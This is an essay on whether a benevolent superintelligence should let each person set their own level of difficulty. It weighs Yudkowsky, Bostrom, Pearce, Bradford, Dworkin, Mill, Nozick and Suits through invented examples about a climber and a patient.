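# Letting Each Person Choose Their Own Difficulty: Does It Settle the Dispute Between Strivers and Those Wanting Relief?

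## The dispute and the proposed settlement

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. People disagree about how much difficulty such a system should remove from human life. Some, called strivers here, would want it to leave real obstacles for them, or for humanity, to overcome by their own efforts. Others want relief, and would want it to solve their problems as soon as it can. An obvious settlement is to let each person decide how much help to take, as players of a video game pick a difficulty level.

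Both sides of the dispute assume that the superintelligence is benevolent and reliable, that is, that it aims at people's good, understands what they ask for, and gives help that works. This is a large assumption. The AI researcher Nate Soares told The Great Simplification (2025), a podcast, that even the optimists building AI see "like a 10% chance" that it kills everyone. Soares compared them to engineers who invite passengers onto an aeroplane without landing gear and plan to build the gear in flight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, grants the assumption. Bostrom supposes that AI development has gone well and produced a "solved world", in which no practical purpose requires human effort any more, and asks what would then give life a point. Granting the assumption removes most ordinary worries about relying on machines, such as a cure with unforeseen side effects,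 but people would still want different things.

### What people would want if they thought it through

What someone asks for can be a poor guide to what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

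Extrapolated volition extends this idea beyond a single missing fact. It is what a person, or humanity, would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Thinking faster rules out plans that a person would drop after another week's thought, and being more the person one wishes to be rules out desires that people disown. Yudkowsky's Fred at one point decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky adds the condition that people had grown up further together. He calls the volition "coherent" in the title because the superintelligence should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

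Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation's distance short if the person would readily agree once someone explained the point, medium if agreement would take long education and argument, and long if the present person could make no sense of the result. He uses "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one and would complain if they didn't. Wishes about difficulty seem prone to muddle. A climber can refuse all rescue while in camp, beg for it on the rock face, and resent it a week later.

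Nobody knows how to compute any of this. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, recommends it as a goal for an AI only to builders who are extremely confident that they can aim an AI at something so complicated. The proposal is less demanding as a standard for argument, because people can ask what they would want at their best without a machine to work it out.

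The dispute about difficulty also appears, on a small scale, in the example of Fred's boxes. Yudkowsky writes that a helper who knows where the diamond is might advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes, hand B over, quietly move the diamond into A, or let Fred choose wrongly so that he takes more care with boxes in future. The helper can know that Fred wants the diamond without knowing how much of the finding he wants to do himself.

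Yudkowsky thinks humanity would want the superintelligence to apply "emergency first aid to human civilization", but not to do humanity's work or decide humanity's future. He calls this a guess, based on the idea that people's considered wishes are more likely to converge on a need the more obvious it is. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking has similarly observed that people readily agree they want less illness and poverty, but start to disagree when asked what society should be like instead. Neither claim rests on much evidence, and Yudkowsky thought so little of speculation about what humanity's extrapolated volition would favour that he made members of his mailing list donate $10 to his institute for the right to argue about it for 48 hours.

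It is also unclear what counts as "first aid". The term surely covers a burst appendix and not an unproved theorem, but ageing could be classed either way. Yudkowsky describes ageing as a rule of nature diametrically opposed to what he would prefer, while other people regard it as part of a human life.

### When people at their best still differ

Suppose people thought the matter through and some of them still wanted obstacles that others wanted gone. Arbital's rule for disagreements in general is that a superintelligence should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and stay out where they don't. Nearly everyone would want protection from an AI that would turn them into paperclips, but people's wishes about pizza toppings might never converge, so a superintelligence should provide the protection and leave the toppings alone.

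This rule works less well for difficulty than for toppings, where everyone can eat what they like if a superintelligence stays out. If it leaves difficulty alone, strivers keep their obstacles but sick people stay sick, so staying out favors the strivers.

Suppose Ana wants to climb a dangerous mountain and prove a theorem, both unaided, while Ben has a painful disease and wants it gone today. A superintelligence that kept out of human affairs would fail Ben, and one that solved every problem it could find would prove Ana's theorem before she started. The same person can also hold both attitudes. Ana would probably take the cure if she caught Ben's disease, and Ben, once well, might take up chess and refuse all advice on his openings. Soares holds both in the essay *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, guessing that a good future leaves people "real decisions that have real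 consequences" and also ends a great deal of senseless death. The disagreement is mostly about which problems a superintelligence should leave to people, and to which people.

People who disagree about pizza toppings can order separately, which suggests a way to settle this dispute. A commenter on Soares's essay proposed that a superintelligence look at the world as a game developer does, work out from what people say and do "what difficulty level each human wants to experience", and adjust the world to match. Under the opt-in arrangement, each person instead sets their own difficulty, and the superintelligence solves problems for anyone who asks. Ana asks for no help on her mountain, Ben asks for a cure, and both seem to get what they want.

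The two versions give different results whenever a person resembles Fred. Under an arrangement based on requests, Ana, exhausted and short of oxygen near the summit, may ask for and get something she would reject after a night's sleep. An arrangement based on predictions could correct for this, but then Ana would no longer be choosing her own difficulty in any ordinary sense.

### Four settings

The proposal to let people choose is incomplete until somebody decides which problems the choice covers, how much help the superintelligence gives, how quickly a person can reverse a choice, and what happens to someone who hasn't chosen. Novelists have worked through these details more patiently than most theorists. One example is the ending of Alexander Wales's novel *Worth the Candle*, which a reader adapted for newcomers as *my favorite depiction of utopia*. In it, an all-powerful mind called the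 Authority takes over the world, abolishes scarcity within minutes and sends everyone a personal assistant to ask how they would like to live.

Coverage comes first because few problems belong to one person alone. Wales's Authority grants any wish at once "except insofar as it affects other thinking people". A farmer gets a stack of gold by pointing at the road. A mother who wants her dead son back has to wait an estimated three hours while the Authority consults the boy's father and friends. People who want to have children must petition. Coverage can also vary among one person's own problems. Ana might refuse all help with the climb but still want a bad knee mended before she sets out.

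People can receive different amounts of help. With the theorem, a hint might be the name of a technique, a rescue might be the news that the lemma Ana has spent a year on is false, and a full solution is the proof. On the mountain, the equivalents might be a weather warning, an airlift, and instant transport to the summit. Ben has little use for anything short of the full solution. Wales describes a series of heavens that offer different amounts of help. In the high ones, people get more or less whatever they think of. In the middle ones, their own work keeps some value. In the lowest, they do all the work themselves and can hurt one another and die. The Authority also supplies difficulty on request. It offers a professional thief a world stocked with investigators, reasoning that she would not enjoy stealing unguarded things.

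AI developers already face this question on a small scale. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, lists human agency and faithfulness to human intent among five values for the company's models. A model has some reason to weigh these two values against each other when a student asks for a finished proof but would learn more from a hint.

Switching from difficulty to relief may not take the same amount of time as switching back. In Wales's story, anyone who has consented to pain can withdraw that consent at any moment and for any reason, although in the lowest heavens a person who does so has to leave. A designer could instead require a day's notice, or a year's. Switching from relief back to difficulty is sometimes impossible. Once Ana has read the proof, she cannot unlearn it without having her memory edited, but if she turns down a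 hint on Monday, she can still ask for it on Tuesday.

Some people have made no choice, such as infants, patients in a coma, people who have never heard of the offer, and people who cannot make up their minds. Wales's Authority helps some of them before they ask, despite the name "opt-in". Its avatar appears in a children's ward, heals every child before anyone has spoken, and then invites them to say if they would like to be ill again. The Authority justifies such healing by saying that consent was in some cases self-evident, which is easy to accept for a sick child but harder for an old man who has never mentioned his deafness. Other people have a condition that affects their ability to choose. One character has a head injury that has dulled his thinking for years, and when the avatar asks whether he would like to be better, he nods. He consents while his thinking is still impaired, and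 can fully understand what he agreed to only after he is healed.

A few options per setting produce many possible arrangements. With two options for coverage (all of a person's own problems, or all except disease), three for the amount of help, three for reversal (at once, after a month, never) and two for the default (help or no help), there are already 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36. Two simple invented arrangements, compared with Wales's lowest heavens, show how much they can differ.

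| | Help at a word | A month's notice | Wales's lowest heavens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems a person may keep | All their own | All their own except disease, which the superintelligence cures in everyone | Nearly all, including pain and the risk of death |
| Amount of help | Whatever they ask for | Hints at first, anything after a month | None from the Authority once people have settled in |
| Reversal | At once | After a month | At once, but the person must leave |
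| Someone who has chosen nothing | No help | A cure for disease and nothing more | Healing where consent seems obvious, then an assistant to explain the choices |
| Ana breaks a leg alone on a ridge | Home in seconds, if she asks | Advice on making a splint | Off the ridge if she withdraws consent, and out of that heaven |
| Ben wants his disease gone | Cured when he asks | Cured before he asks | Healed before he moves in; if he falls ill later, he leaves or relies on human doctors |

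All three count as letting people choose. Under the first, Ben stays ill if he is unconscious when the offer arrives. Under the second, Ana may die because of a decision she made three weeks earlier and has since regretted. Two people could therefore agree on the principle of individual choice and still disagree about the settings. Letting Ana pick her own coverage, amount of help and speed of reversal would ease that disagreement somewhat. But she cannot pick her own default, because a default applies to people who have not yet picked anything, so at least one setting has to be decided by something other than individual choice.

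Three objections apply to most proposals in this family, including the generous ones. First, some problems are shared, so solving them or leaving them unsolved affects many people, whatever each of them chose. If a stranger asks for the proof of Ana's theorem, the theorem is no longer open for her or anyone else. Second, an easy option, meaning help that a person can take at any moment to end a difficulty, may rob a chosen challenge of its stakes, which are what the person stands to lose by failing. As one reader of Wales's story put it, "A stake you can revoke was never staked." Third, if Ana tries to restore the stakes by self-binding, that is, by restricting or penalising her later choices in advance, she needs a benevolent superintelligence to keep refusing her even when she is hanging from a rope and begging it to stop.

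## What strivers want and what those wanting relief want

### The case for striving

The superintelligence could put Ana on the summit in an instant, so strivers need to explain why she should want to walk. Yudkowsky's explanation starts from computer games. People who predict that machines will do all the work often add that humans will play much better games than today's instead. But games contain tasks that take effort, so players will want software that gets them through the hard parts. If one programmer is making the game harder while another is making it easier, it would be simpler to make it easy from the start. Yudkowsky argues that this reasoning ultimately leads to a person staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

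Yudkowsky thinks this reasoning is wrong because it treats winning as the only point of playing. The absence of a disease is a condition of the world at a single moment, which he calls a "3D state", and once it holds nobody needs to do anything more about it. A game of chess is a "4D state" because it takes place over time, and a player who skips to the final position loses most of what made the game worth playing. Yudkowsky thinks people with a long future ahead need goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach, because they will finish the goals that are only good to reach.

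Yudkowsky uses a race to show what a worthwhile pursuit requires. The other runners must be real, and the runner must be able to lose, be conscious of running, and use her own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button marked "Win". No outside power may have picked the winner. A superintelligence could break this last condition out of kindness. If it stilled the wind whenever Ana was about to fall, she would reach the summit with no real chance of failing, even if she never found out about the help.

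But these conditions come in degrees. Yudkowsky admits that a runner did not design her own leg muscles, and thinks a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between their designers. Ana will use boots, a rope and a map that other people made, and she would struggle to say exactly where help begins.

When Soares tells people that superintelligent friends would make most problems easier to fix, they often raise the same worry, asking whether a problem-free life wouldn't be terrible. In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Soares agrees that an AI could destroy the value of the future by aggressively solving everyone's problems and giving people everything they ask for. The warning about giving people everything they ask for is awkward for the opt-in arrangement, which is designed to do that. The arrangement would do a good deal of harm to someone who can't stop asking,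 though little to someone who asks for little.

### Difficulty and achievement

Yudkowsky cares about effort because he doesn't want to become a more passive sort of being, a "happy blob". People who wouldn't mind being a happy blob need another reason, and the philosopher Gwen Bradford offers one in her book *Achievement*, whose theory she summarises in a guest post for *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford 2016). She defines an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in some product. An acorn that grows into an oak has achieved nothing by this definition, and neither has someone who wins the lottery.

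What an achievement produces need not be worth anything. Bradford argues that being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, yet the first ascent of Everest was a great achievement. A passenger flown to the same spot by helicopter would have achieved hardly anything, so the difficulty must matter. Competence matters too, because someone who struggles towards a goal in complete confusion deserves no credit for the result. But Bradford does not require that the method usually work. The development of penicillin involved a good deal of luck and still counts as an achievement, so Ana's climb can count even if she reached the summit partly because of a break in the weather.

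Difficulty also depends on who is doing the task. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most people, but it is for Jim, a one-armed person in Bradford's example. By the same reasoning, Ana's proof would be no less of an achievement if a superintelligence could prove her theorem in a second.

Bradford explains why difficulty would be good by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Reason is the usual example, and Bradford adds the will. Every achievement exercises both, because its difficulty exercises the will and the competence it requires exercises reason. If this is right, nobody can give Ana the good she is after, because even if the superintelligence put her on the summit, she would not have exercised her will to get there.

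An obvious objection is that the theory seems to imply we should wash clothes with a basin and a washboard. Bradford replies that people often choose to do things the hard way. They bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and since people spend their leisure on things they want to do for their own sake, their hobbies are evidence of what they value. The reply works well for difficulty that people choose. It is weaker for difficulty they don't choose, such as a toothache, because their hobbies don't show that they value it. Tying his shoelaces is an achievement for Jim only because he is missing an arm, and it would be monstrous to withhold a new arm from him for that reason. Bradford never suggests otherwise. She says that difficulty is not the most important value and that obligations to other people often outweigh it.

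Real difficulty also brings a risk of failure. In *Failure*, Bradford treats failure as bad in its own right if achievement is good, but argues that its badness is not simply the opposite of achievement's goodness. So failing may be worse for Ana than just missing the view, and a striver has to want the chance of success enough to accept that risk.

### The case for relief

The case for relief usually begins with the harm done by delay. In *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2002), Bostrom describes a dragon that eats ten thousand people every evening and, centuries later, a hundred thousand. People get used to it, and the king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time. While he is at war with a tiger that has killed one farmer, his court loses a petition for money to build a weapon against the dragon. When the court finally debates the weapon, the king's adviser on morality calls the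 shortness of life a blessing and says killing the dragon would undermine human dignity, while a small boy says he wants his granny back.

The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom took most of the adviser's phrases from real opponents of longer life. He estimates that about 70 people die for every minute of delay. That is roughly 100,000 a day, the number the dragon eats daily by the end of the story, and more than the population of Canada each year. When the weapon works, the king's first thought is that they could have started years earlier and saved millions of lives.

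The fable also includes a delay that makes sense. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist says the missile is ready, but the king sends her back to check everything again, even though 700,000 people will die in that week. A miss would set the project back about four years, and the dragon would kill about 146 million people in that time, so the extra week is justified if it makes a miss less likely by only half a percentage point. The superintelligence assumed here is already reliable, so nobody needs to wait for more checks. A striver who wants it to leave ageing alone for a while needs another reason, strong enough to justify 100,000 deaths a day.

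Bostrom (2026) has since made the argument about superintelligence directly, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building the technology to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In the simplest version of his model, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Building superintelligence at once would then lengthen the average life unless the risk of it killing everyone exceeded 97%, because 40 is about 3% of 1,400. The model counts only the interests of people alive today.

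We can apply the same arithmetic, with no risk at all, to the strivers' worry that life without obstacles would be worth less. If years simply add up, the 40 ordinary years would be better only if a year without obstacles were worth less than a thirty-fifth of a year now. A striver can answer that lives don't add up like that or, more sensibly, that curing ageing would still leave plenty of obstacles.

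The philosopher David Pearce cares more about suffering than about death. In HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), Pearce argues that biotechnology should end suffering in every creature that can feel it. Pearce does not deny that art, friendship and scholarship are valuable, but a reminder of them does not help someone who has just caught a hand in a door, because severe pain takes priority over everything else while it lasts. Physics gives no special status to the present moment or to any one person, so Pearce concludes that if agony is wrong for one person, it is "wrong for anyone, anywhere", and equally urgent. Nobody could have prevented most of the suffering of two hundred years ago, but people who can prevent suffering share the blame for letting it go on.

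The appeal to physics is the weakest step, because physics doesn't rank anything as urgent, including Pearce's own toothache. But few people need physics to agree that a stranger's agony matters. The harder question for strivers is whether suffering does any good. Pearce answers the claim that it builds character by pointing to learned helplessness, in which a person or animal stops trying to escape a bad situation after long experience that nothing works. Pearce says that better mood makes people more motivated and more robust.

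This evidence is about prolonged misery, so a cold week on a mountain may well do Ana good. But most hardship looks more like Pearce's cases than Ana's. A baby with malaria did not choose the illness, cannot learn from it, and may die of it. Some adults say an illness taught them something, but they are the ones who survived, and they might have learned as much from a difficulty they chose. Striving looks good in examples like races and theorems partly because people can understand these challenges, prepare for them and usually stop.

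Defenders of hardship also have a poor record. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* recalls that when doctors began to offer painless childbirth, the American professor of obstetrics Charles Delucena Meigs called labour pains "salutary", and that in 1847 a medical journal printed the view that pain was necessary in surgery. Pearce expects today's defence of emotional pain to sound as quaint one day. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of people who defend hardship, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong. Unlike Meigs, who defended a pain he would never feel, Ana wants to face cold and exhaustion herself.

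### How much each side concedes

Strivers concede a lot to those wanting relief when they describe the future they want. Soares would end senseless death, misfortunes that strike good people for no reason, and horrific, irreversible consequences for "a brief lapse of judgment." A badly tied knot on a dangerous mountain is such a lapse, so if we take Soares literally, Ana would be caught when she fell. She would face less real danger than she asked for, but she could still fail to reach the top.

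Yudkowsky concedes at least as much. He says that someone who has worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years, gaining skills and friends along the way, should "shut up and take it" if an alien superintelligence offers the cure for thirty dollars. He argues that one patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of the research. Commenters on Soares's essay say much the same.

Yudkowsky replied to Pearce in *Serious Stories* (2009), which starts from the old advice that good stories need conflict and pain. A life with no setbacks would make a dreadful story, and Yudkowsky wonders whether it would also be a dreadful life. One possible answer is that stories need striving but not pain. Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is probably right that technology could abolish suffering, but leans towards removing only the pain that destroys people, and making them stronger so that the remaining pain frightens them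 less. This would leave a world with "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". Yudkowsky admits that this may appeal only because it is the smaller change, and ends undecided.

Those wanting relief have little objection to voluntary difficulty. In the moral of his fable, Bostrom warns that people freed from the dragon would face a frightening void and would have to work creatively to keep their long lives dynamic and meaningful. Pearce would raise people's ordinary level of happiness but keep differences above it, so that success would still feel better than failure and people would still have a reason to act. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could still do so. He also points out that the few people who are unusually happy all the time tend to be energetic and productive. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *David Pearce*, he stresses that the project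 is compatible with many different values.

So Pearce could let Ana climb, and might expect her to climb better. They would probably disagree about what should happen when she fails. Pearce would keep the ways pain and guilt guide behaviour but remove the unpleasant feelings. Ana may want failure to hurt because she doubts she would care about the summit otherwise, and nobody has lived in a way that would show whether she is right.

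### Six wishes

Hardly anyone wants all difficulty or none, so it is more useful to ask what each person wants. The wishes in the dispute fall roughly into six kinds.

1. **To strive oneself.** Ana wants to climb the mountain and prove the theorem unaided.
2. **To have one's striving needed.** Clara, a village doctor, wants to treat people who would be worse off without her. If a superintelligence cures everyone, she keeps all her skill and has no use for it.
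3. **That people in general strive.** Someone may believe that humanity should earn its future, and be sorry to see other people take the easy way even when they are happy with it.
4. **To be relieved oneself.** Ben wants his disease gone today.
5. **That others be relieved, including those who cannot ask.** The boy in the fable wants his granny back. Pearce wants help for animals, which will never file a request.
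6. **Not to be pressed either way.** Ben doesn't want his neighbours to call him weak for taking the cure, and Ana doesn't want an employer who expects the finished proof by Friday.

One person can have several of these wants. Clara may want to be needed and also want her patients to be well, and on a bad night she will notice that the two conflict.

Bradford's theory helps separate Clara's wish from Ana's. An achievement does not need a valuable product, so Ana can have hers in a world where nobody needs the result. But Bradford adds that a valuable product makes an achievement more valuable. A doctor's achievement has this extra value when she saves a life, but not when the patient would have lived anyway.

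### Wishes about other people's lives

Some of the six wishes are about the wisher's own life and others are about how other people live. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew this distinction in a February 1976 New York Review of Books essay on admission to American law schools. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, while an external preference is about which goods and opportunities other people get. According to a summary by the website BLTC Research, my wish to be rich should count, but my wish that someone else be poor should not.

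Dworkin asked whether a Texas law school could have defended excluding black applicants on the ground that the policy satisfied more preferences than it frustrated. In a prejudiced society, the policy might do so. Dworkin replied that counting preferences this way is unfair once it includes external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get, even though it seems to count everyone equally. A person's chances then depend on how much others respect them, as well as on how many people want the same thing.

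Dworkin's milder example is a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 would use neither but admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 to 50 if officials count everyone's wishes, but the theatre wins by 50 to 40 if they count only what people want for themselves. Dworkin calls the first result double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their admirers' wishes as well as their own. The same would happen if the 20 instead thought the theatre immoral.

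Dworkin had public officials in mind, but a superintelligence that decides whose wishes to satisfy faces the same problem. Ana's wish to climb and Ben's wish for a cure are both personal. They would compete if the superintelligence had time for only one, but it has plenty for both. Letting each person choose meets these two wishes more directly than it meets any of the others.

The wish that people in general should strive is an external preference. If a million people want Ben to stay ill for the good of his character or humanity's, Dworkin's rule gives their wish no weight against his. That seems right, but the wish that others be relieved is external too, so the rule, applied in the same way, would also give no weight to anyone's wish that an unconscious stranger be cured.

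A reader named Michael Winger raised a similar difficulty at the time, asking what would become of welfare programmes and charity, since they seem to depend on external preferences. Dworkin answered in The New York Review of Books that July that there is nothing wrong with having external preferences, and that every liberal has some, but that their popularity cannot justify a policy. Whether or not a welfare programme is popular, it can be justified equally well by the personal preferences of the people it helps, or by what Dworkin called an ideal argument, which is based directly on a principle such as fairness.

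This answer helps those who want others relieved more than it helps strivers, because they can appeal to the sufferers' own interests. The unconscious stranger has an interest in waking up, and an injured dog wants its pain to stop. Someone who wants Ben to struggle can't appeal to Ben's interests in the same way. Strivers can still make an ideal argument, that a humanity that exercises its will is better than one that doesn't, whatever people happen to prefer, and they could borrow a premise from Bradford. Dworkin's rule allows that argument, though it stops them from winning by counting how many people share their preference. But to use the argument against Ben, they would have to show that the exercise of his will matters more than his pain, and Bradford's remarks about the limits of difficulty give them little help.

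A rule about which wishes to count also doesn't stop people from having them. Under the opt-in arrangement, someone who wants humanity to strive will see others ask for help, and someone who wants everyone relieved will see people suffer because they never asked for it. Both may keep campaigning to change the arrangement.

Clara's wish is harder to classify. Dworkin admitted that personal and external preferences can be too entangled for any practical test to separate. His example was a white student who prefers white classmates, a preference about the student's own company that often grows out of contempt for other people. Clara feels no contempt for anyone, and her wish is about her own working life, but she can have what she wants only if her patients lack a better doctor. Some of them might prefer her anyway, because they like her or because they too want to live in a village where people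 depend on one another. She would still know that they could manage without her, and no setting she chose for herself would change that.

The wish not to be pressed is personal, but other people can frustrate it without breaking any rule. Although the arrangement guarantees Ben's right to accept a cure and Ana's right to refuse a proof, Ben's neighbours may still stop inviting him to dinner afterwards, and Ana may find that no one will hire a mathematician who needs ten years for what her colleagues get in a second. Protecting them would mean restricting what the neighbours may think of Ben or what employers may ask for.

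## The case for letting each person set their own difficulty

The simplest argument for letting people choose is that they differ, so no single level of difficulty could suit both Ana and Ben. John Stuart Mill made this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that a man can't get boots that fit unless someone makes them to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is hardly easier.

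Mill thought people differ not only in their tastes but also in the conditions they need to develop, as plants need different climates. A way of life that keeps one person alert and happy can therefore be "a distracting burthen" to another. If so, forcing hardship on Ben or comfort on Ana would stunt them. He also wanted people to try "experiments of living" at their own risk, partly so that others could learn from the results.

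Mill thought that choosing does people good in itself. Mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and people who merely follow custom don't use them. People who choose their own plan of life have to observe, judge, decide and stick to the decision. This favors letting people set their own difficulty over having a superintelligence work out the right level for them, even if the superintelligence would make fewer mistakes.

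A superintelligence probably would make fewer mistakes, which weakens another part of Mill's case. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct is that the public usually interferes wrongly. He adds that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own situation far better than anyone else can. But a reliable superintelligence might know Ben better than Ben does, so this argument has little force here. The argument from difference survives, because a superintelligence that understood both people perfectly would presumably still recommend a mountain to Ana and a cure to Ben. But only Mill's point about exercise explains why it shouldn't arrange both without asking them.

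### Choosing a community

Some kinds of difficulty require other people. Ana can work on her theorem alone, but she can't by herself set up a village in which neighbors depend on one another's harvests. In *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes a world in which people choose among whole communities.

In Nozick's thought experiment, you can imagine any world you like and live in it, but its inhabitants can also imagine worlds and leave yours for one of their own. You couldn't be an absolute monarch, because your subjects would leave for a world containing all of them and not you. You also can't stipulate that they prefer your world to all others. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

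Clara, the village doctor, wants her patients to need her, but her wish alone could not keep them in such a world. If they can get a cure elsewhere, they will stay only if they too like living in a village that relies on a human doctor. Such a world still offers her more than an individual setting does, because nothing she chooses only for herself can make others need her. If everyone in the village gave up the superintelligence's medicine, they would need her for as long as they stayed.

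Nozick's real-world equivalent is a "framework", a wide range of communities that people can join if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and try to reshape. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Yogi Berra and Edmund Hillary, and asks the reader to describe the one society that would be best for all of them. The reader would have to decide, for example, whether life there would be serene and secure or full of danger and chances for heroism. Nozick finds it incredible that one answer could suit everyone. Even people with the same values weigh them differently, so they would make different trade-offs.

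Nozick also argues that people are too complicated for anyone to design the best society in advance, so it is better to let them try many communities and leave the ones they dislike, a process he calls a filter. This argument has the same problem as Mill's, because a superintelligence might be able to predict the results. But a superintelligence would make the framework easier to run. Nozick admits that in practice people find it hard to learn about other communities and to move, and that some communities would keep their members ignorant or try to stop them from leaving. He leaves open how anyone could control a central authority strong enough to prevent this. A benevolent superintelligence could make information and travel very easy to get, and could protect everyone's right to leave. It would find it harder to supply willing neighbors, since if only three people want to live by subsistence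 farming, they are too few to form a village.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes similar communities, graded by difficulty, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia* (2024). He doubts that sport would stay interesting in a solved world. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands how biology and training combine, so an unknown lifter may turn out to be brilliant. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they would lift next year, a few people with ideal genes would compete to follow the ideal regimen most closely, and one of them would lose for missing a session to attend a funeral.

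A lifter who gave up the computer's advice would not solve the problem if her rivals kept theirs. She needs a place where nobody has it. Alexander imagines one where nobody really understands genetics or training and everyone has a randomly selected biological body. He also imagines Amish-like farmers who go hungry if the corn fails, and people who live as Napoleon in a simulation, with little or no memory of any other life. He asks whether there could be "an archipelago of different utopia levels" for people who prefer different amounts of difficulty.

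Alexander asks this without working out an answer, but the idea adds to Nozick's. A hard island could give someone an exciting life without recreating the hardships of the past, such as the starving peasants and smallpox victims of eighteenth-century France. Alexander suspects there is a sweet spot between misery and boredom. He also wonders whether moving between levels would be more interesting than staying at one. If so, Ana might spend a hard century on one island and rest on another.

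### Avoidable obstacles

People may suspect that hardship on an island they chose is only play-acting. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). In his longer definition, players pursue a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, and they use only the means that the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means in favor of less efficient ones, and the players accept them just because they make the activity possible. A marathon runner wants to reach a line 42 kilometers away, may not take a taxi, and accepts the ban because there would be no marathon without it.

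"Unnecessary" in this definition means avoidable, not easy. The 42 kilometers are just as long when the runner could take a taxi. Likewise, a superintelligence that could prove Ana's theorem would turn her work into something like a game without making any step of the proof easier for her. Her reason for doing it would change. Someone who wanted only the result would find her method absurd. Suits made this point about choosing inefficient means in ordinary life, but in a game the inefficiency is essential.

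Ben's disease is not a game by Suits's definition, because he did not choose it. An epidemic in Clara's village is not a game either, unless her patients agreed to live without the cure. The definition therefore supports only difficulty that people choose for themselves.

According to Antunes, in *Utopia, "Game-Playing," and Formalism*, Suits also made the bolder claim that game-playing would be the central activity of an ideal society. The opt-in arrangement doesn't depend on this claim, since Ben can ignore games entirely. That is a strength, because games may not satisfy everyone who wants a purpose. Bostrom suggests that AI could design engaging challenges for people, which he calls "artificial purpose", but the philosopher Matthew Hammerton, reviewing Bostrom's book, expects some people to keep asking what the point is if all human effort is redundant.

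Alexander reports a clever scheme from Bostrom's book for people who want to make a difference to someone. One person pledges to be sad unless another completes some feat. The second can then save the first from sadness, and the first has given the second a purpose. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, as Clara surely would. A more natural version is to play for a team whose town badly wants it to win.

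### Comparing the rules

An invented example shows what free choice achieves. Suppose Ana's life is worth 10 to her with challenge and 4 without it, while Ben's is worth 2 to him with hardship and 9 with relief. The last two columns of the table add a complication, explained below.

| | Ana | Ben | Total | Ana, if she minds Ben's relief | Total, if she minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship for all | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
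| Relief for all | 4 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 10 |
| Free choice | 10 | 9 | 19 | 7 | 16 |

Free choice has the highest total, at 19. We can doubt the totals, because adding Ana's points to Ben's assumes that both measure well-being on the same scale. Even without that assumption, free choice leaves neither of them worse off than a uniform rule would. Ana gets 10 and Ben gets 9, which is the most each could get under either rule.

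The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers either. People who choose freely can pick whatever a uniform rule would have given them, so free choice can't leave them worse off if they choose well and other people's choices don't affect them. I think this is the best argument for the opt-in arrangement, and that the second condition is its weakest point.

Suppose Ana believes that people should earn their comforts, and loses 3 whenever Ben is relieved. Free choice now gives her 7, while hardship for all would give her 10. The total under free choice is still the highest, at 16, but Ana has a reason to vote against it, and would even if she lost only 0.1. She also can't offer Ben enough to stay ill, because he would want something worth at least 7 to him, and his staying ill is worth only 3 to her.

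Free choice can lose even its lead in the total if there are more strivers, without any of them feeling more strongly than Ana does. With a second striver just like her, free choice still wins, by 23 to 22. With a third, hardship for all wins by 32 to 30, because under free choice the three strivers lose 9 between them and Ben gains only 7 from his cure.

When both sides care strongly about what the other does, free choice can produce a result that both like less than another. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in 1970 with an example that Econlib, an economics website, retells. Mr. Prude would like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it himself than have Mr. Lewd enjoy it. Mr. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would most like Mr. Prude to read it. If each decides for himself, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer that only Prude read it.

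The same thing can happen to Ana and Ben. Suppose Ana loses 8, instead of 3, whenever Ben is relieved, and Ben loses 8 whenever Ana struggles, because he can't bear to think of her on that mountain. Free choice then leaves Ana with 2 and Ben with 1. If Ana gave up her climb and Ben kept his disease, she would have 4 and he would have 2. Each would be living the life the other wanted for them, and both would be better off by their own standards.

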